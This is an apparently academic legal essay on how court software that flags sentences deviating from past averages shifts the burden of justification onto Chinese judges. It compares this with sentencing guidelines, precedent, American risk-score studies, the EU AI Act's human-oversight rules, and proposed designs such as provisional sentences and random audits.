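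China has a stricter rule, which predates the current software. Cai Xilei (蔡曦蕾, 2023) explains in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, a comparison of sentencing systems, that Chinese judges may adjust the sentence they reach under the guidelines by up to 20%. If the result still seems disproportionate, the adjudication committee must set the sentence. A judge who calculates 30 months can therefore choose anything from 24 to 36, but needs the committee to impose 20. An American judge could impose 20 months without a committee, but would have to explain the lower sentence.

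An unequal burden to give reasons can also protect people. Cai, drawing on a 1995 article, writes that Dutch law requires judges to give specific reasons for imposing a heavier sentence than the prosecutor requested, for refusing a defendant's request to avoid custody, and for imposing prison at all. These rules deliberately favour the defendant by making harsh sentences harder to impose than lenient ones. A deviation alert that treats lenient and harsh sentences alike lacks this protection and favours only sentences near the average.

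Requiring equal effort is therefore too strict. It is more defensible to require only that rejecting the output not be so burdensome that it deters judges who have good grounds. How much burden is acceptable then depends on how much deference the norm deserves.

### What differs when software computes the norm

Sentencing guidelines and precedents both have identifiable authors. The US Sentencing Commission votes on its guidelines, and Congress can block an amendment. Precedents come from judges who heard the arguments and signed their reasons. Nobody wrote the average of past sentences in this way, because the judges decided individual cases and none of them endorsed the average as a rule for later ones.

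People do make choices that shape the average, such as which cases to compare and which facts to count. In *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* (2020), a study of how AI changes courts and where its limits lie, Ma Changshan (马长山) argues that whoever turns legal rules into code gains a power to rewrite them. Court officials and engineers do most of this work, with few lawyers, scholars or members of the public involved. Ma expects them to build their own institutions' preferences into the code.

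Ma also sees a strength in computed norms. A model trained on a large archive of cases draws on far more experience than any judge or panel has, and individual prejudices may cancel out across so many decisions. This is a good reason to consult the model but a weaker one for making judges justify departures from its norms, since a norm can be informative even if no one had the authority to impose it.

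The American guidelines are also public, so anyone can work out the range, but an outsider cannot see the threshold for a deviation alert. Suppose a program flags lenient sentences at one standard deviation below the average but harsh ones only at three above. Judges who wanted to avoid alerts would drift towards longer sentences, and defendants would not know why. To address this kind of imbalance, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes that those who use an algorithm should ordinarily have to justify a lopsided pattern of errors and disclose enough about the design for the public or an oversight body to check it.

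Parties also need a chance to contest the norm. A lawyer can argue that a precedent concerned different facts, but cannot answer an alert that only the judge and the division chief have seen. American defendants have had trouble even with tools they knew about. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the court could not verify the company's secret method and told judges to be cautious. When such a tool makes an error, neither the company nor the authorities have to justify it in any structured forum. But the paper describes these tools as simple enough to audit, and attributes the lack of accountability to institutions that don't require audits. The same is probably true of an alert based on an average and a standard deviation.

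An appeal shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a program flags a burglar's sentence of 16 months because 200 earlier sentences average 10. The judge keeps the sentence, the defendant appeals, and the higher court upholds it and fully explains why break-ins deserve more. Under a system of precedent, that ruling could change how every lower court sentences burglars, but in the program's data it only raises the average from 10 months to 10.03, about a day. Unless someone rewrites the program, the next judge who follows the higher court will set off the same alert.

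Precedent also serves a different purpose in China than in common-law systems. Commenting on Yuan's account of case searches, Clarke writes that a common-law court has reason to decide a case a certain way because it decided a similar case that way before. What other judges are currently doing matters much less there, but on Clarke's reading it matters most in Chinese practice. Clarke also noted that the parties' lawyers contributed little to the searches, although they could have done much of the work at their clients' expense. When courts maintain a norm for their own consistency, the parties have little part in shaping it.

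These objections do not apply to every alert. A warning that a draft omits a compulsory fine rests on a statute, which has an author, a public text and a route of appeal. Shanghai's calculator for dangerous driving starts from official guidelines. In such cases the judge answers to the law, which the software only points out. The inversion argument applies mainly to alerts that treat past results as the standard.

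### Where the costs fall in Chinese courts

The formal duty to respond to guiding cases does not fit the argument. When a party cites a guiding case, the court must state whether it followed the case and why. It therefore owes an explanation either way, though writing "the facts are the same" may be easier than distinguishing the case.

Deviation alerts work differently, because only judges whose drafts differ from the usual result receive them. Ma describes a further step in Shanghai's 206 System, citing a press interview with the SPC official He Fan. If a judge insists on a draft that differs from similar judgments, the system automatically sends it to the division chief for discussion. A judge who changes the draft to match avoids that discussion. Ma does not mention a written explanation, and He Fan described what the system does, not how often judges insist.

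This account fits Luo's report that judges must justify deviations to court leaders, and Fan's argument that appraisal rewards judges who keep to preset standards. Together they make it likely that departing has drawbacks for judges in at least some courts. With drafting assistants, the drawback is the time it takes the judge.

The claim that judges risk nothing by agreeing with the software is an exaggeration. They remain liable for life for serious errors, whatever the software's output, and a losing party can appeal. But these consequences are rare and come late, and only when someone discovers that the result was wrong. A judge who departs from the software's recommendation faces a discussion with the division chief right away, even when the departure is correct.

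In Europe and Britain, by contrast, frequent agreement with an algorithm attracts suspicion. Data-protection guidance there warns that if reviewers agree too often, regulators should treat the algorithm's decisions as solely automated, which brings legal restrictions. In 2019, France banned using judges' personal data to evaluate, compare or predict their professional conduct. Wang considers the French position too cautious. The ban would rule out a personal deviation score, but it also makes unusually harsh judges harder to identify.

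### Do judges agree by default?

The evidence for this step is the weakest. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation and still overrode them about half the time. The higher acceptance of AI-supported proposals in Shanghai may reflect easier cases or better predictions.

Other American research also suggests that judges resist advice. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole and found that the scores had modest effects on decisions at most. The first randomised trial in working courts covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool, 70% of the time and made errors about as often as judges who had not seen the scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool lost influence over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence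 does not show judges relying too heavily on such tools.

Like the Kentucky results, these studies are good evidence that a recommendation alone rarely controls a judge, but they don't test what happens when the judge's superior also receives it. Judges in Chinese courts with strict supervision could therefore plausibly agree with recommendations by default, but nobody has shown that they do.

The conclusion partly holds even if judges resist, because the arrangement can reverse who must justify what without changing any sentences. A judge might depart from the usual sentence in 20 cases a year and persuade the division chief every time. The software would have changed none of the results, but the judge would have had to defend 20 decisions against an average that nobody had to defend.

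### When would a duty to explain reduce errors?

Making it harder for judges to depart from a program's recommendations might still be worthwhile if they often depart for bad reasons. In an invented example, a program makes recommendations in 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. Two judges, Gao and Qian, each hear all 100 cases and notice 6 of the 10 mistakes. But Gao also wrongly doubts 9 of the 90 sound recommendations, while Qian wrongly doubts only 2.

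Both judges act on 90% of their doubts if they don't have to explain themselves, but on only 50% if they do. Otherwise, they accept the recommendation.

| | Errors without the duty | Errors with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Gao: wrong recommendations accepted | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Gao: sound recommendations rejected | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| **Gao: total** | **12.7** | **11.5** |
| Qian: wrong recommendations accepted | 4.6 | 7.0 |
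| Qian: sound recommendations rejected | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| **Qian: total** | **6.4** | **8.0** |

The duty prevents about one error by Gao and causes between one and two by Qian. A formula gives the general rule:

errors = 10 − share of doubts acted on × (mistakes noticed − sound recommendations doubted)

The bracket is positive if a judge notices more real mistakes than they imagine false ones, and anything that discourages departures then adds errors. If it is negative, discouraging departures reduces errors. The duty makes no difference at 6 false doubts and helps above that number. But Gao would then do better still by accepting every recommendation, which would leave only the program's own 10 errors. So where the duty helps in this way, human review was already making the results worse.

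Real courts probably have judges of both kinds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 American bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult, which the researchers had to collect separately from case reports. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address predicted little. A uniform duty to explain departures would restrain useful departures as well as harmful ones.

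The example assumes that the duty discourages good and bad doubts equally, which may be wrong. Having to write a reason could expose a weak doubt while leaving a strong one intact. Suppose judges with the duty act on 80% of their correct doubts and 30% of their mistaken ones. Gao's errors then fall to 7.9 and Qian's to 5.8, both lower than they would be without the duty. Whether a duty works this way depends on what makes departing difficult. If the difficulty is finding a reason, a judge who can point to the break-in on page 40 has little trouble. But if departing means a week's delay or an irritated superior, the judge faces that however good the reason is.

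A court would also struggle to tell whether it had a Gao or a Qian. Researchers can check whether a defendant returned to court, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that it is much harder to measure whether a legal opinion is correct or damages are set at the right sum. A court might use the average itself as the test, and every departure would then count as an error. Under the duty, Qian's apparent errors would fall from 7.2 to 4.0, and managers could sincerely report an improvement even though Qian's real errors had risen from 6.4 to 8.0.

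The totals also count all errors equally. A prison sentence six months too long and one six months too short may not be equally bad, and a court that weighed them differently could reach a different conclusion about the same judge.

### Consistency and the loss of judicial power

The best argument for accepting some of these drawbacks is that judges differ more than they should. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that judges often follow regular decision rules, but that these rules vary from judge to judge, so similar cases have different outcomes. Wu's figures from Beijing support the same conclusion. A defendant who gets an extra four months because of how the court assigned the case has a legitimate complaint, even if each judge's reasoning looks sensible on its own.

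Some of this variation helps no one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared American bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. These figures come from a model built for research and a narrow question about risk, so they do not carry over to a Chinese program that averages sentences, but they do show that unaided human judgment is far from a perfect standard.

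But consistency is valuable only if judges converge on defensible sentences. Wang warns that software can narrow the spread of sentences around an average that is too high or too low. After the English riots of 2011, courts imposed severe sentences to deter others. A model trained on those sentences would recommend similar severity in calmer times, and judges who followed it would be consistently too harsh. Wang would have the software apply stated principles of punishment instead of copying past results.

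Wang also objects that an alert compares only final sentences. It doesn't show whether a gap comes from the judge's view of how serious the crime was or of how likely the offender is to reoffend, so a judge who has to explain the gap must first guess what caused it.

Zhang Linghan warns of a broader loss, in which court AI narrows judges' discretion and may let technology companies erode judicial power. Narrower discretion is not a decisive objection, since guidelines and precedent narrow it too, and some of what they remove is arbitrary. The risk that judges lose power to technology companies is more serious.

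Companies can gain power where a court buys a finished product and lacks the staff to examine it. The court then works to the supplier's choice of facts and thresholds, although no judge adopted it. In the best-documented courts, though, judges and court staff do much of this work themselves. Shanghai's judges propose and test alerts, and Shenzhen assigned 11 judges to its drafting system. In these courts, power seems to move mainly from the judge who hears the case to colleagues who build the tools and leaders who receive the warnings. Zhang's warning about what trial judges may lose is well founded, but there is less evidence that companies gain the most.

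### Would freer human review be enough?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives reasons to doubt that letting judges reject the software freely would be enough, even if the problem is the burden of departing from it. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

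Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. People defer to wrong output, reject sound output and struggle to tell the two apart. Explanations often make them trust a system more without helping them catch its mistakes. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges' overrides often led to more detention and fell more heavily on Black defendants, as in Kentucky.

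On this view, promising that a person will make the decision can do harm by making a poor tool seem safe. It also shifts blame onto that person. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. A Chinese judge could be blamed in a similar way, because court leaders choose the software but the judge signs the judgment and bears the liability.

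Green finds a contradiction in *Loomis* that also applies to the 2022 Opinions. Wisconsin's supreme court approved the use of the risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and in that case its use needs a better defence. The SPC calls AI output a mere reference but also expects it to make judgments more uniform, which can happen only if some judges change their minds because of it.

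Green's critique is a little too sweeping in light of later research. Some judges outperform the algorithm, and judges who saw scores in the randomised trial did no worse than those who did not see them. But the main point holds. A judge's freedom to reject the output does not show that the judge will reject it in the right cases.

Green would therefore move the burden of explanation to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify this in writing and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. This answers the inversion argument more directly than free rejection does, because the court that adopts the norm would have to defend it before any judge had to defend a departure. Chinese courts have no equivalent requirement.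 The SPC consults on its national policies, but a local court can introduce an alert without publishing the threshold that triggers it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act relies on the kind of oversight that Green criticises. The Act classes as high-risk any system that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

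The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight resemble the Chinese judge's right to decline assistance, though they are binding law and more detailed. Neither text limits the burdens that may be placed on a judge who rejects the software's output. A European court could arguably ask its judges for a written reason whenever they override the software and still comply with Article 14. A rule that a superior must approve each override would be harder to defend, because the judge would then seem to lack the authority that the Act requires. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, which the 2022 Opinions do not give to litigants.

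No one can yet compare the results because the European Union postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Designs that would change the balance

Courts could ask judges for reasons whether or not they follow the software. Cai proposes something close to this for sentencing. For every sentence, the judge would fill in a standard sheet with the starting point, the additions and the adjustments for each factor, and would explain any departure from the guidelines in writing. Some courts already keep such sheets in their internal files. Cai would put the reasons for departures into a database so that other judges could debate them and adopt the good ones. Unusual sentences would then help develop the norm as well as set off an alarm.

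The drawback is time, since five extra minutes per case would add up to 62 hours a year for a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases. Judges would soon use a stock sentence, such as "consistent with similar cases", and the explanations would become pointless. A court could limit the duty to contested cases and ask for something specific, such as the strongest fact in the file for the recommendation and the strongest against it.

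A judge could record a provisional sentence before the software shows its own. Green lists this among the few measures with some experimental support. The court could also see how often judges changed their minds and in which direction. The measure suits software that recommends a sentence better than a drafting assistant, which summarises the file before the judge has formed a view. Supervisors should not see the provisional sentence. If they could, a cautious judge would enter a guess at the average.

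The same passage in Green mentions that some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override, which is much closer to the Chinese practice. Green lists this as a mechanism that researchers still need to evaluate, without endorsing or condemning it.

Judges could explain a departure in the judgment, where the parties can answer it, instead of to a division chief. This need not take long. According to a 1983 account that Cai cites, German judges took about four minutes to explain even the most minor sentences aloud to the defendant, and within five weeks they also wrote full reasons that a higher court could review. Chinese criminal procedure law does not require judges to give equivalent reasons for sentences, and Cai finds that the reasons they do give are often formulaic.

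Public reasons would counter hidden pressure only if the judgment also disclosed any alert that led the judge to change the draft. Disclosure has its own risk, because a well-written explanation could win acceptance for a bad recommendation. Wang cites research in which people felt fairly treated if the judge explained the sentence, even when the judge had relied on an opaque tool.

**Information without an alert.** Software can show judges how sentences in similar cases vary without telling them, or their superiors, which result is normal. New South Wales in Australia built such a database because its judges opposed binding guidelines. By Cai's account, it held more than 400,000 sentencing records from 1990 to 1998 alone. A judge can search for comparable cases, see the range and read the details. This keeps most of the information and removes the report to a supervisor. But it will do little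 about a judge who is corrupt or doesn't use the database. Such systems also need lasting support. A project in four Canadian provinces ended after its trial period, and Scotland's lapsed when political pressure for it eased.

**Random audits of agreement.** Alerts direct supervisors towards departures, so they miss errors in the recommendations a judge accepts. In the example of Judge Qian, over 1,000 cases with the duty to explain, Qian departs from 40 recommendations and is wrong in 10 of those cases. Qian accepts the other 960, including 70 that are wrong. A supervisor who reads only the departures finds an error in one of every four files, a higher rate than among the accepted recommendations, but can find at most 10 of the 80 errors.

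If the court also checked a random tenth of the agreements, auditors would read 96 more files and could expect to find about seven errors. That would suggest that dozens more lay in the unread files and that the program needed attention. The auditors should come from another court and decide each case from the file before they see the recommendation or the judgment, so that the same number does not anchor them too. They should report errors both to those who appraise the judge and to the people who maintain the software, because a missed break-in that misled one judge will probably mislead the next.
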